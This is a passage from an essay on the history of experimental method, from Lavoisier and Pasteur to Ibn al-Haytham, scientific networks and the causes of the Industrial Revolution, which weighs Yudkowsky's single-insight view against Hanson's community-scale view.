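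Discoveries then came fast. Joseph Black identified carbon dioxide in the 1750s and Henry Cavendish described hydrogen in 1766. By 1774 Joseph Priestley had made oxygen and Carl Scheele had made chlorine. This is the kind of rapid specialised progress that Yudkowsky had in mind, but it followed the invention of a particular instrument, and chemists had been experimenting for generations without it.

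### Lavoisier's mercury experiment

In his 1789 textbook, *Elements of Chemistry*, Lavoisier describes an experiment that combined most of the five practices. To find out what air is made of, he put four ounces of mercury in a glass flask with a long bent neck, which led under a bell jar standing in more mercury. The flask and jar together held about 50 cubic inches of air, a little under a litre. He marked the level of the mercury in the jar, noted the temperature and pressure, and lit a furnace under the flask.

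He kept the mercury just below boiling for twelve days. Small red specks appeared on the surface on the second day, grew for four or five days and then stopped. After everything cooled, between 42 and 43 cubic inches of air remained, about a sixth less than at the start. The remaining air put out a candle and suffocated animals within seconds. The red specks weighed 45 grains, or about 2.4 grams.

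He then heated the red powder more strongly in a small retort. It broke down into 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of oxygen, in which a candle burned dazzlingly. He mixed the oxygen with the 42 cubic inches of spent air, and the mixture behaved just like ordinary air.

The weights also match. The powder weighed 3½ grains more than the mercury Lavoisier recovered from it. He put the weight of oxygen at about half a grain per cubic inch, so the gas he collected weighed between 3½ and 4 grains, which means no significant amount of material had entered or escaped.

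He found a similar match between the weight gained and the weight of gas consumed when he burned iron in oxygen. A hundred grains of iron gained 35 grains, and the 70 cubic inches of gas that disappeared also weighed 35 grains. These figures look rounded, but the gain is close to the modern value of about 38 grains. His estimate that air is 27% oxygen was less accurate, since the true share is about 23% by weight.

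He compared the same air before and after heating, corrected the volumes to a standard temperature and pressure, and reversed the change. He had no unheated second flask as a control, but the reversal largely served as one. If the mercury had picked up its extra weight from the furnace, recombining the two gases would not have restored the original air.

Lavoisier repeated the experiment several times, because it was hard to save all the air and all the powder in a single run. He also warned readers that he would often combine the results of two or three experiments into one account, a practice a modern journal would object to.

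### Experiments and the phlogiston dispute

Most chemists in Lavoisier's time believed that things give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that the evidence was much more evenly balanced than textbooks suggest when, as they often do, they present Lavoisier's experiments as the refutation of this idea. In 1784 Cavendish pointed out that adding oxygen to a substance is equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water. He thought it would be very hard to decide between Lavoisier's theory and the phlogiston theory by experiment, and he kept the phlogiston theory.

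Lavoisier made serious mistakes. He thought that all acids contain oxygen, which Humphry Davy later disproved by showing that hydrochloric acid contains none. Because of this belief, Lavoisier expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid. He looked for the acid in 1777 and again in 1781–82, and failed to notice that he was making water. He also believed that heat was a material substance.

Chang lists 24 people who resisted Lavoisier's system or stayed neutral, though a few died before it was complete. The 24 include Priestley, Scheele, Davy and James Watt, and many were excellent experimenters. Chang concludes that no theory of scientific method explains why chemists suddenly adopted Lavoisier's system, partly because the change was less sudden and less complete than in most accounts.

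This weakens the idea that adopting the method was enough for chemists to get the right answers, but it does not show that the method was useless. Chemists in both camps came to accept that metals gain weight when they burn and that hydrogen and oxygen make water. Later chemists kept these results but abandoned both phlogiston and Lavoisier's theory of heat.

### Was chemistry late?

The historian Herbert Butterfield titled one chapter of *The Origins of Modern Science* "The postponed scientific revolution in chemistry". According to *Chemistry* (2015), he meant that Lavoisier's new chemistry arrived in the 1770s and 1780s, about a century after Newton's *Principia*.

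Historians have objected to Butterfield's label on several grounds. *Disciplinary Identity And The Chemical Revolution* (2015) links it to an older, positivist view of history, in which historians look for the point when a subject becomes a proper science. Bowler and Morus argue that the early chemists already considered themselves part of the new science, and that Boyle drew no sharp line between his chemical experiments and his others. They also doubt that the seventeenth century produced a single scientific method that chemistry could have been late to adopt.

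Yudkowsky's argument has a problem whether Butterfield or his critics are right. If Butterfield was right, chemists saw physicists experiment successfully for a century but could not copy their success, so knowing about the method was not enough. If his critics are right, chemists had most of the method by 1660, yet their most famous advances came more than a century later. The history of the pneumatic trough suggests that the delay arose because chemists needed ways of handling their own materials, which physicists could not supply.

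### Experiments on living things

Biologists did not need chemists to teach them to experiment. In the second century the Greek physician Galen tied off the tubes between an animal's kidneys and its bladder to show where urine comes from. The bladder stayed empty until he untied them.

In 1628, a generation before Starkey's notebooks, the English physician William Harvey used arithmetic and intervention to argue that blood circulates. He supposed that the heart pushes out half an ounce of blood at each beat and beats a thousand times in half an hour. That makes 500 ounces, far more than a body contains, so the same blood must be going round. He also tied a cord around a person's arm and varied only its tightness. When the cord was tight enough to stop the arteries, the hand turned cold. When he loosened it a little, the hand swelled, because blood could enter through the deep arteries but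 not leave through the veins near the skin.

Van Helmont trusted weighing as a method and used it to study a willow tree. According to Bowler and Morus, he planted the tree in 200 pounds of dried earth and gave it nothing but rainwater for five years. The tree grew from 5 pounds to 169, the earth weighed the same as before, and he concluded that the new wood was made of water. His measurements were good, but he had not controlled for the air, from which plants take their carbon, because it did not occur to him that air could matter.

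The Italian physician Francesco Redi used a proper control in 1668 to test the common belief that rotting meat turned into maggots. He put a snake, some fish, some eels and a piece of veal in four flasks and sealed them, then filled four more flasks in the same way and left them open. Maggots appeared only in the open flasks, where flies could get in. To rule out a lack of fresh air as the cause, he repeated the experiment with fine gauze over the flasks, which let in air but kept out flies, and again no maggots grew in the meat. Redi still believed, however, that plants themselves generate the grubs found in their galls.

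Lavoisier later used a different kind of control on a medical question, a clear case of an experimenter taking the same basic idea from one domain to another. In 1784 he and Benjamin Franklin served on a royal commission that investigated "animal magnetism", an invisible fluid that supposedly cured the sick. The commissioners blindfolded people and found that the subjects reacted when they thought someone was magnetising them, whether or not anyone was.

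### Pasteur and the same idea two centuries later

Redi had not settled whether microbes could arise by themselves. In 1748 John Needham, an English priest, boiled broth, corked it and found it full of microbes a few days later. He concluded that they could. In 1765 the Italian biologist Lazzaro Spallanzani boiled his broth for longer, sealed the glass by melting it, found no microbes and concluded the opposite. Needham answered that so much heat had spoiled the air in the flask.

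Louis Pasteur, who had trained as a chemist, answered Needham's objection around 1860. He boiled nutrient liquid in flasks with long, S-shaped necks. Air could pass through the open neck, but dust settled in the bend. The liquid stayed clear for months. When he broke off the neck, or tilted the flask so that the liquid touched the dust, microbes grew within days.

Like Redi's gauze, the bend in the neck of Pasteur's flask let in air and kept out the suspected cause, which was flies for Redi and microbes for Pasteur. This is good evidence that one idea served many problems. But the two experiments were nearly two hundred years apart, and in that time investigators had to learn what microbes were, how to see them and how to kill them.

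Even in Pasteur's day, experimenters did not know enough to hold everything else fixed. Pasteur's opponent Félix Pouchet found microbes in hay infusions that he had boiled, and Pasteur's supporters suspected careless work. In 1876 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn described the real reason: a bacterium common in hay forms spores that survive boiling. The rule "hold everything else fixed" is general, but knowing what to hold fixed takes detailed knowledge of the subject, which Hanson would call content.

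### Bernard's programme for physiology

The French physiologist Claude Bernard made the most explicit case for a shared method in his *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine* (1865). He argued that living bodies obey laws as strict as those of physics and chemistry, and that physiologists should therefore study them in the same way.

One of Bernard's examples began with some rabbits from the market. Rabbits normally have cloudy, alkaline urine, but the urine of these was clear and acid, like a meat-eater's. Bernard guessed that nobody had fed them for a while and that they were living off their own flesh. When he gave them grass, their urine turned cloudy and alkaline, and when he starved them, it turned clear and acid again. He repeated this several times, then got the same result with a horse. Finally he fed rabbits cold boiled beef, and their urine stayed clear and acid. He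 had used intervention, repetition and reversal, much as Lavoisier had with mercury.

However, Bernard did not think that physiologists could simply copy chemists. An animal is so complicated that an experimenter can never list everything that might differ between two cases. So he recommended operating on two similar animals in the same way, but removing the organ being studied from only one. Comparing the two accounts for the effects of surgery, including those nobody has thought of. Chemists working with pure substances had much less need for this kind of comparison.

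Bernard also distrusted averages. He made fun of a physiologist who collected urine from a railway station lavatory to analyse the "average" European urine. Biologists later found that they needed averages because animals and plants vary so much. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher, who worked at an agricultural research station in England, showed how to assign treatments to plots of land at random and how to judge whether a difference in yield was larger than chance would produce. Random assignment, now standard in medical experiments, came from work on crops rather than from physics or chemistry.

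### Was the timescale very short?

Any date for the arrival of a method is partly arbitrary. The table compares an early experimental work in each field with a later one that historians often treat as the start of the field's modern form.

| Field | Early experimental work | Later landmark | Years between them | Years after Newton's *Principia* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | William Gilbert on magnets, 1600 | Newton's *Principia*, 1687 | 87 | 0 |
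| Chemistry | Boyle's *The Sceptical Chymist*, 1661 | Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry*, 1789 | 128 | 102 |
| Physiology | Harvey on the circulation, 1628 | Bernard's *Introduction*, 1865 | 237 | 178 |

The later landmarks are different kinds of work. Newton and Lavoisier each presented a system, while Bernard mostly presented a research programme, which he wrote after making his main discoveries. A historian who ended the physiology row with an earlier work could shorten the gap by several decades.

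These gaps are short by the standard of earlier civilisations, which was Yudkowsky's comparison, but they are still long. About 1,450 years passed between Galen and Harvey, and for most of that time physicians treated Galen as the authority. Physiologists had an excellent example of an experiment in 1628, before Boyle or Newton had published anything, yet their field was the slowest of the three to take its modern form. If physiology had lacked only the method, Harvey's successors should not have needed two centuries to modernise it.

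The comparison with earlier civilisations also does not show what caused the difference. Europe in 1700 had a new attitude to experiment, but it also had printed journals, better instruments and many more investigators than Galen's Rome. Why experiment became a lasting institution in Europe is a separate question.

### One rule or several styles?

Philosophers disagree about whether the sciences share a single method. *Psychology as a Science of Subject and Comportment* quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who met a teacher proud of teaching the scientific method instead of just facts. Weinberg replied that he had no idea what the scientific method was. His reply casts some doubt on the view that the method is a definite idea that one person can teach another.

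Michael Strevens's *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) makes the best case for a single idea. He thinks modern science rests on an "iron rule" that scientists must settle their disagreements by empirical evidence alone. In private they may favor a theory because it is beautiful or suits their religion, but they may not use such reasons in their published arguments. Since evidence is the only way to win, scientists put enormous effort into tedious measurements that nobody would otherwise bother to make.

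Starkey tested even his divine revelations in private but wrote allegories for the public, which is almost the reverse of what Strevens describes. If Strevens is right, chemistry was missing a rule about what could count as an argument in print, rather than laboratory practice, which the alchemists already had. The phlogiston dispute also fits his account, because Cavendish and Lavoisier both argued from experiments. They disagreed about what the evidence supported, but the rule does not require scientists to agree about that.

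Ian Hacking thought there were several methods. He built on the historian Alistair Crombie, who had identified six styles of scientific thinking in Europe: mathematical proof, experiment, building models by analogy, classification, statistics, and explaining things by their historical development. Hacking argued that each style introduces its own kinds of objects and standards of evidence. He also treated laboratory work as a style that began in Boyle's time, in which people use apparatus to create phenomena that do not occur in nature.

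Biology fits Hacking's picture well. Linnaeus classified plants and animals, Mendel counted peas, and Darwin explained species by their descent. Darwin did experiment, soaking seeds in salt water to see whether they could have crossed an ocean, and found that 64 of 87 kinds still germinated after 28 days. But his main argument rested on fossils, the geography of species and their resemblances, which he could observe but not manipulate.

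In papers published in 2001 and 2002, Carol Cleland argued that sciences of this kind, which reconstruct particular past events, work differently from experimental sciences but no less well. Experimenters test a general claim by varying the conditions, while historical scientists compare several explanations of the same event and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains far better than the rest. Her standard example is the layer of iridium in rocks from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, so the layer strongly favoured an asteroid impact as the explanation for the extinction.

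Cleland attributed the difference to an asymmetry in time. An event usually leaves many traces, and a few of them can show that it happened. But a few of its causes rarely guarantee that it will happen, so an experimenter has to check for other conditions that might have affected the result.

Strevens can accept nearly everything Cleland says, since the iron rule covers evidence from fossils and iridium as well as from laboratory experiments. Yudkowsky can accept it less easily, because his claim is specifically about the experimental method. If he meant controlled experiments, his claim leaves out much of biology. His claim covers all of biology if he meant the iron rule, but that rule provides no guidance on how to design an experiment.

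### Do some fields move faster because of their method?

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt made a claim that would help Yudkowsky if it were true. In a paper in *Science* called "Strong Inference", Platt observed that some fields, such as molecular biology and high-energy physics, were advancing much faster than others. He did not think their problems were easier or their researchers cleverer. He credited a procedure that they followed systematically:

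1. Think of several rival hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Divide the surviving hypotheses into more precise ones and start again.

This is a definite idea that a person could teach in an afternoon, and Platt thought it would speed up any field. He supported this claim with striking examples but did not measure how often fast and slow fields used the method. In 1965 Everett Hafner and Susan Presswood compared the method with the history of research on the weak nuclear force, part of one of Platt's own model fields, and found that it did not fit. In 2001 William O'Donohue and Jeffrey Buchanan added that researchers can never list all the possible hypotheses, so eliminating the ones they have thought of may leave them with a false one. They also pointed out that Platt had not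 shown that the method caused the fast progress.

Molecular biologists in 1964 had other advantages. They had recently acquired X-ray diffraction, the ultracentrifuge and radioactive tracers, and they were studying bacteria that reproduce in under an hour. Testing Platt's claim would require comparing fields with similar tools but different habits of reasoning, and nobody has done this convincingly.

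### Counting methods in major discoveries

Alexander Krauss, who studies science at the London School of Economics, has tried to replace such examples with counts. His *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) examines 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from popular lists of great scientists and discoveries. He read the main publication for each one and recorded whether it used observation, experiment and the testing of a hypothesis.

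He found all three in 71% of the discoveries, and in 75% of those since 1900. Observation was the most common, at 94%, followed by hypothesis testing at 81% and experiment at 75%. About half of the prizewinning discoveries in astronomy and in economics and the social sciences combined all three, compared with three quarters of those in physics and around 90% of those in chemistry and medicine, so Yudkowsky had picked two of the fields that best fit his claim.

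These numbers depend on how Krauss classified the discoveries. He counts the structure of DNA as a discovery without an experiment, because it relied on X-ray images. But preparing a fibre of DNA and firing X-rays at it is an experiment by most people's standards. He also looked only at successes. If 75% of failed projects used experiments too, the method would not explain why some projects succeeded.

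Krauss argues that the common feature of major discoveries is the use of sophisticated methods or instruments, which he found in every Nobel-winning case. However, his definition includes mathematics and statistics as well as lasers and centrifuges, so it is hard to imagine a modern discovery that would not qualify. The finding that particular tools recur is more informative. Statistical methods alone contributed to 62% of all the discoveries.

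In a follow-up, Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, looked at where such tools come from. Of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, 149 were themselves new methods or instruments. He also picked out ten tools that researchers had used most in later prizewinning work:

| Tool | Year | Inventor's field | Some fields that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction | 1912 | Physics | Chemistry, materials science, biomedicine |
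| Centrifuge (Theodor Svedberg's ultracentrifuge) | 1924 | Chemistry | Biology, clinical medicine |
| Modern statistics | 1925 | Statistics and genetics | All sciences |
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | Physics | Nuclear medicine |
| Electrophoresis, which separates molecules by electric charge | 1930 | Chemistry | Biology |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | Physics | Biology, medicine |
| Partition chromatography, which separates mixtures | 1941 | Chemistry | Biology |
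| Nuclear magnetic resonance | 1946 | Physics | Chemistry, biology, medicine |
| Maser and laser | 1954 | Physics | Astronomy, medicine |
| PCR, which copies DNA | 1985 | Chemistry | Genetics, medicine |

Biologists or doctors use all ten, and nine of them came from physicists or chemists. So biology took a great deal from physics and chemistry, but in the twentieth century much of this was equipment and technique. In earlier times, the fields had borrowed from each other. Luigi Galvani's work on electricity in frogs led to a dispute with Alessandro Volta, during which Volta invented the battery. Davy then used batteries to isolate sodium and potassium.

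The origins of these tools partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Krauss reports that the inventors were usually trying to overcome a fault in an existing tool. Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope was too limited for studying small particles. His student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge could not separate proteins well enough. This resembles Hanson's long series of improvements. But one or two people made each tool, six of the ten cost under $1,000 in today's money to develop, and researchers in several fields then made major discoveries with them. That pattern fits Yudkowsky's view, although Krauss chose the ten because they had proved so useful.

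Krauss (2025) makes a related argument in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, which examines the origins of more than 350 fields. If he is right, new methods keep opening up new fields, which is hard to reconcile with the view that science came from a single trick discovered in the seventeenth century.

Researchers also seem to be spending more of their effort on methods. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, trained a program to recognise papers whose main contribution is a new method and ran it on more than three million papers. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to about 40% in 2019. Among the most cited 1% of papers, the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Krauss and colleagues attribute the change mainly to cheap computers,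 larger datasets and more work across disciplines.

A change in the records may partly explain the sudden jump. Web of Science, one of the researchers' two databases, began to include abstracts routinely in 1991, and a program that classifies text works better with more text. The long rise also appears in the other database, Scopus. It began in the late 1980s in the natural sciences and about ten years later in medicine. If computing is a fair comparison, a useful method now spreads between fields much faster than it did in Bernard's time. But the researchers counted papers about methods and did not measure whether discoveries came faster as a result.

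### One idea, or a collection?

The easier test for the experimental method is whether it was used across domains. Redi worked with flies, Lavoisier's commission with blindfolded patients, Pasteur with microbes and Bernard with rabbits, but all of them compared cases that differed in the suspected cause. They therefore shared a method as well as the word "experiment". The main exceptions are subjects in which nobody can intervene, such as the history of life.

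The case that the method was a single idea is weaker. Galen was already doing experiments that involved intervention in the second century, alchemists were weighing materials and repeating experiments before 1660, Boyle's generation made open reporting respectable, and random assignment became standard only after Fisher. Each addition made the earlier parts more useful, so in Yudkowsky's 2008 terms the method was a cascade rather than an insight.

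Two narrower candidates come closer to being a master trick. One is control, which is specific enough to teach and has worked in many fields. But Lavoisier did some of the most important work in chemistry without a separate control, and Harvey's successors had good examples of control for two centuries before physiology began to advance quickly. The other is Strevens's rule about evidence, which covers every science but leaves scientists to invent nearly all of the practical work. Chemists and biologists both drew on practices that many kinds of investigators already shared, rather than borrowing either candidate from each other. Each field had to work out for itself how to apply those practices to gases, broth or living animals.

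## Did science need a new idea or a large enough community?

People were doing good experiments centuries before science began to advance steadily. Hanson attributes the delay to the early experimenters being too few and too isolated. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a blog post from June 2008, he wrote that a scientific way of thinking had appeared in many times and places and was not much use by itself. He guessed that the key to industry was "networks of science-like specialists", which could not form until the economy reached a critical scale and density. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he extended the argument to science itself, supposing that people had probably tried similar behaviour many times before, but on too small a scale.

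A year before the 2008 post, Hanson had favoured a slightly different explanation. *Hanson Joins Cult* (2007) discusses the political scientist Arthur Melzer's argument that before the nineteenth century great thinkers often hid their real views behind obscure writing, and that readers admired them for it. Hanson's best bet was that modern growth began when enough intellectuals gained status from clarity instead of ambiguity and formed a network that exchanged short, clear summaries of new insights. A network needs a certain number of people, but even a small group could adopt a norm of clarity. Starkey, the alchemist who kept clear notebooks but wrote allegorical books, had colleagues but, by this account, followed the wrong norm by writing obscurely.

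### What each explanation predicts

If science had to wait for someone to think of experimenting, there should be no careful experiments before about 1600. If it had to wait for a large enough community, there should be early experimenters whose work nobody continued.

The second prediction is less decisive than it looks, because either a larger readership or a new attitude could make the number of experimenters grow. Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss a pile of uranium, which sustains a nuclear reaction only if each splitting atom causes at least one more to split on average. Experimenters likewise need an average of at least one successor each for their work to continue. Suppose an experimenter's work reaches 20 readers who could continue it, and each has a 1 in 40 chance of doing so. Each experimenter then has half a successor on average, and a typical line of successors ends after about two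 people, including the first. If printing triples the readership to 60, the average rises to 1.5 successors and the number of experimenters grows. It also grows if the readership stays at 20 but a new attitude raises the chance to 1 in 10.

Finding early experimenters who had no successors would show that the idea of experimenting already existed, but not that the community was too small. People may instead have lacked another idea that made experiments seem worth continuing.

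### Ibn al-Haytham's optics

Ibn al-Haytham, a mathematician from Basra who worked in Cairo, wrote his *Book of Optics* in the early eleventh century. Many earlier writers had held that the eye sees by sending out rays. He argued that light travels from objects to the eye, and he supported his account of light with experiments, which he regularly called *i'tibar*.

In one of them, he placed several lamps at different points in front of a small opening into a dark room. Each lamp made its own patch of light on the far wall, in a straight line with the lamp and the opening. When he covered one lamp, only its patch disappeared, and it came back when he uncovered the lamp. He concluded that light from different lamps can pass through the same opening without mixing.

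Ibn al-Haytham's lamp experiment had nearly everything Lavoisier's mercury experiment had. He changed one lamp, left the others alone for comparison, reversed the change and described the procedure clearly enough for a stranger to follow. He also explained how to build a graduated copper instrument for studying how light bends as it passes between air, water and glass. He was weaker on measurement, since he gave no table of the angles he found. Some historians also doubt that he carried out every experiment as he described it.

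Ibn al-Haytham had readers, but they were far apart. The first person in the Islamic world known to have developed his optics substantially was the Persian scholar Kamal al-Din al-Farisi, more than 250 years later. Al-Farisi used a glass sphere full of water as a model raindrop and traced light through it to explain the rainbow. At almost the same time, the German friar Theodoric of Freiberg, who knew Ibn al-Haytham's work through a Latin translation, reached a very similar explanation with a very similar experiment. Neither man knew of the other. René Descartes published the next major advance on the rainbow in 1637.

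Magnetism has a similar history. In 1269 Peter Peregrinus, a French scholar, described how to find the poles of a lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock. He also showed that each piece of a broken lodestone has both a north and a south pole. William Gilbert took the subject much further 331 years later, in his book of 1600.

These cases count heavily against the claim that nobody had thought of experimenting, and they are what Hanson would expect. They also suggest that a lack of printed texts had kept the lines of research so short. A printer in Augsburg published Peregrinus's letter in 1558, and Gilbert's book followed 42 years later. Ibn al-Haytham's *Optics* appeared in print in 1572, and 32 years later Johannes Kepler published his own theory of vision, which built on that tradition. But two cases prove little, and much else had changed by 1600.

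China is harder for Hanson to explain. In about 1100 it had roughly 100 million people, more than western Europe had in 1600, as well as printed books and an official postal system. It also had able investigators such as Shen Kuo, an official who recorded in about 1088 that a compass needle points slightly away from true south. Yet no lasting experimental science followed. Hanson could answer that the number of specialists in contact with one another matters, not the number of people or books. But he would then have to explain why specialists in nature formed a network in Europe and not in China, which he can't do by pointing to population.

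### A faster chain of experimenters

In 1644 Evangelista Torricelli, in Florence, described what happens when someone fills a glass tube with mercury and turns it upside down in a dish of mercury. The column drops to about 30 inches and stays there. Torricelli thought the weight of the air was holding it up.

Marin Mersenne, a friar in Paris who wrote to scholars all over Europe, brought the news to France, and Blaise Pascal repeated the experiment at Rouen in 1646. Pascal reasoned that there is less air above a mountain top, so the mercury column should be shorter there. In September 1648 his brother-in-law, Florin Périer, carried a tube up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and found the mercury about three inches lower at the summit. A friar spent the day watching a second tube in the town below and saw no change. In 1660 Robert Boyle reported that he had enclosed a similar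 tube in an air pump and the mercury sank as he drew out the air.

Investigators in three countries repeated, tested and extended one experiment within sixteen years. Périer's control was no cleverer than Ibn al-Haytham's covered lamp, but several people were waiting to hear Périer's result.

### Printing, letters, societies and journals

The economic historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated in 2009 that western Europeans produced about 5 million manuscript books in the entire fifteenth century. Printers made about 13 million books between 1454 and 1500, more than 200 million in the sixteenth century and more than 500 million in the seventeenth. Most of these books had nothing to do with science, but anyone who wrote about nature could reach far more readers than before.

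Letters were faster. England opened its royal post to the public in 1635. Henry Oldenburg, the first secretary of the Royal Society of London, used the post to pass questions and results between people who had never met. The modern edition of his correspondence fills thirteen volumes.

Scientific societies made these exchanges permanent. The Accademia del Cimento, an academy of experimenters in Florence, opened in 1657 and closed ten years later, when its patron, a Medici prince, became a cardinal. By then London had the Royal Society, founded in 1660, and Paris had the Academy of Sciences, founded in 1666, so losing one centre did little harm. By 1789 there were about 70 official scientific societies.

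The first two learned journals, one French and one English, appeared in 1665. The historian Derek de Solla Price estimated that about ten scientific journals had been founded by 1750, a hundred by 1800 and a thousand by 1850, including those that soon failed, so the total doubled about every 15 years. Hanson remarked in *Hanson Joins Cult* that the early growth of journals foreshadowed modern rates of economic growth. But the growth in journals was a result of scientific activity as much as a cause of it, and news of Torricelli's experiment had spread across Europe before there were any journals.

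### Was discovery itself a new idea?

The historian David Wootton makes the strongest case that science needed a new concept. In *The Invention of Science* (2015), he argues that when Columbus reached America in 1492, European languages had no settled word for discovery. Educated people thought of knowledge mainly as something the ancients had possessed and later ages had lost. The voyages showed that the ancients had not known some important things. People then began to treat finding something new as an achievement, to argue over who had found it first and to name things after their finders. Wootton traces similar changes in words such as "fact", "experiment" and "evidence", and dates the invention of science to the years between 1572 and 1704.

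If he is right, Ibn al-Haytham's readers lacked a reason to go further. A scholar who thinks of knowledge as a legacy will study a great book and write a commentary on it, as many of them did, while one who hopes to become famous for a discovery will look for something the book missed.

But people can have an idea without a single word for it. Ibn al-Haytham wrote a work on the errors of the astronomer Ptolemy, in which he urged readers to question respected authorities. Wootton also accepts that people experimented long before 1600. He thinks modern science was new because it had a critical community able to judge discoveries and repeat experiments, which is close to Hanson's view. But Wootton gives much of the credit for creating that community to the concept of discovery, whereas Hanson gives it to the size and density of the economy.

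### Mokyr's culture of useful knowledge

Mokyr, who coined the term "macroinvention", thinks both the idea and the community were necessary. The idea, which he associates above all with Francis Bacon, was that people could learn how nature works and use that knowledge to improve everyday life. The community was the Republic of Letters, a loose network of scholars across Europe who wrote to one another and read one another's books.

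Members of this network followed a rule of open science, which meant publishing their findings for others to discuss. No one had to invent the rule. Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016), quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib, calls it an "emergent property", the unintended result of scholars trying to build reputations among their peers. Kling adds that the network relied more on printing and the new postal services than on existing institutions.

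Mokyr also argues that Europe's political division mattered. A thinker who offended one ruler could move to another state or print a book there, so no government could suppress an idea everywhere. Mokyr uses this to explain why China differed, since a single state there had much more influence over which subjects were worth an ambitious person's time.

His account partly supports Hanson, because an important part of scientific practice came from many people's separate efforts to win esteem and not from anybody's insight. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because Bacon's programme was a definite idea that one person could teach another, and it applied to every branch of knowledge. However, Bacon died in 1626, and he explained why people should investigate nature far more clearly than how.

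### Teachers, students and the language of progress

Historians have usually used examples to argue about these explanations, but two recent projects use large datasets. In *Teacher-directed scientific change* (2025), the economic historian Julius Koschnick asks whether students at Oxford and Cambridge took up the new science because of the people who taught them. He collected the records and publications of all 111,242 students at the two universities between 1600 and 1720, and used a language-processing program to identify which subjects each author worked on.

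A student who already liked science might have chosen a scientific teacher, so a simple correlation would prove little. Koschnick dealt with this problem in three ways:

- He predicted each student's college from the student's home region, which has nothing obvious to do with an interest in science.
- He compared students at colleges that a teacher had left with students at colleges where no such departure had occurred.
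- He used the expulsion of teachers after the English Civil War, when the winners removed people for their politics and not for their research.

Koschnick concludes that teachers shaped the direction of their students' research and can partly account for the success of English science. The official curriculum had little to do with that success. His earlier article, *Spreading the Scientific Revolution in English Universities* (2022), describes innovative teachers who introduced students to science while the curriculum stayed the same.

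If the method had been simple enough to learn from a book, it should not have mattered so much who taught a student. Students seem to have gained skills, interests or attitudes from personal contact that they did not get from print, which fits Hanson's emphasis on networks. But Koschnick compared people inside two universities, so he did not test whether the network had to reach a critical size.

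Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, looked for Mokyr's cultural change directly by analysing the wording of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They measured how much each work used the language of science, religion, political economy and industry, and how much it referred to progress. The languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy came to refer more to progress during the Enlightenment. Works on industry, especially those that also combined science with political economy, referred to it more from the eighteenth century onward.

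This supports Mokyr's claim that belief in progress centred on useful knowledge rather than on science alone. The dates are less secure, because a 2024 draft by Almelhem and colleagues, based on 173,031 works, had put the separation of science from religion in the seventeenth century, about a hundred years earlier. If the later date is right, the change in language came well after the Royal Society and Newton's *Principia*, so it cannot have started English science, though it could still have helped industry. Authors may also write about progress because they can see it happening, so the timing alone does not show that the belief came first.

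### Did science drive early industry?

Hanson's guess about specialists was originally about industry. Science's clearest contribution to early industry came from experiments on air pressure. Torricelli and Boyle showed that air presses on everything. Then, in 1690, Denis Papin, a French physicist who had worked with Boyle, built a small cylinder in which steam condensed and the air outside pushed down a piston. Newcomen's engine of 1712 worked on the same principle. Newcomen was an ironmonger, and historians disagree about whether he knew of Papin's work.

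Koschnick (2023), in *On the shoulders of science*, concludes that science and technology interacted more and more during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and that by the end of the period this was making technology more innovative. On this account, science played a growing role in industry, but more than a century after the scientific societies first met.

Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that the main cause was prices. British wages were unusually high and British coal unusually cheap, so machines that replaced workers with capital and fuel became profitable in Britain first. He estimated that a spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once, returned nearly 40% a year on its cost in England but only about 2.5% in France. On this view, French inventors could have designed a jenny, but few French spinners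 would have wanted one. Allen still gives science credit for the steam engine.

If he is right, the scarce ingredient was a reason to build machines, rather than a method of thinking or a network of specialists. Many countries had clever people, but they had more reason to build machines in Britain.

### The supply of mechanics

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tested several of these explanations by comparing the 41 counties of England to see why some had large textile industries by 1831 and others did not.

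They used the 1851 census, which gives people's ages, occupations and places of birth, to estimate how many skilled workers each county had trained. Men over sixty had mostly begun their apprenticeships by the late 1790s, so the share of them who were mechanics and toolmakers roughly indicates local skill half a century earlier. They combined this estimate with farm wages in the 1760s and the size of nearby markets.

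These factors, along with how far north a county lay and its access to coal and water power, explained about 70% of the variation in textile employment. A county with 10% more mechanics had a textile share about 21% larger, other things being equal, while a county with 10% higher wages had a share about 44% smaller. Literacy, the number of banks and distance from coal had no clear effect.

Mechanics might have moved to places that already had mills, or the mills might have led local people to train as mechanics. To check, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, before most of the mills existed. Fees were low where many masters competed for apprentices, so low fees indicate an older tradition of skilled metalwork. When they used the fees to predict the supply of mechanics, the estimated effect of skill was somewhat larger than before,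 but less precise. They also checked traditional trades such as shoemaking and woodworking, where machinery had changed little, and found that mechanical skill did not explain where those trades were located.

The wage finding fits poorly with Allen's argument, because industry grew in the low-wage north while the high-wage textile districts of the south declined. It does not refute him, since he was comparing Britain with other countries, and a cause that operates across a whole country may not explain differences between its counties. Kelly and colleagues reply that French labourers were no cheaper than English ones after adjusting for productivity, and that highly skilled workers cost less in England.

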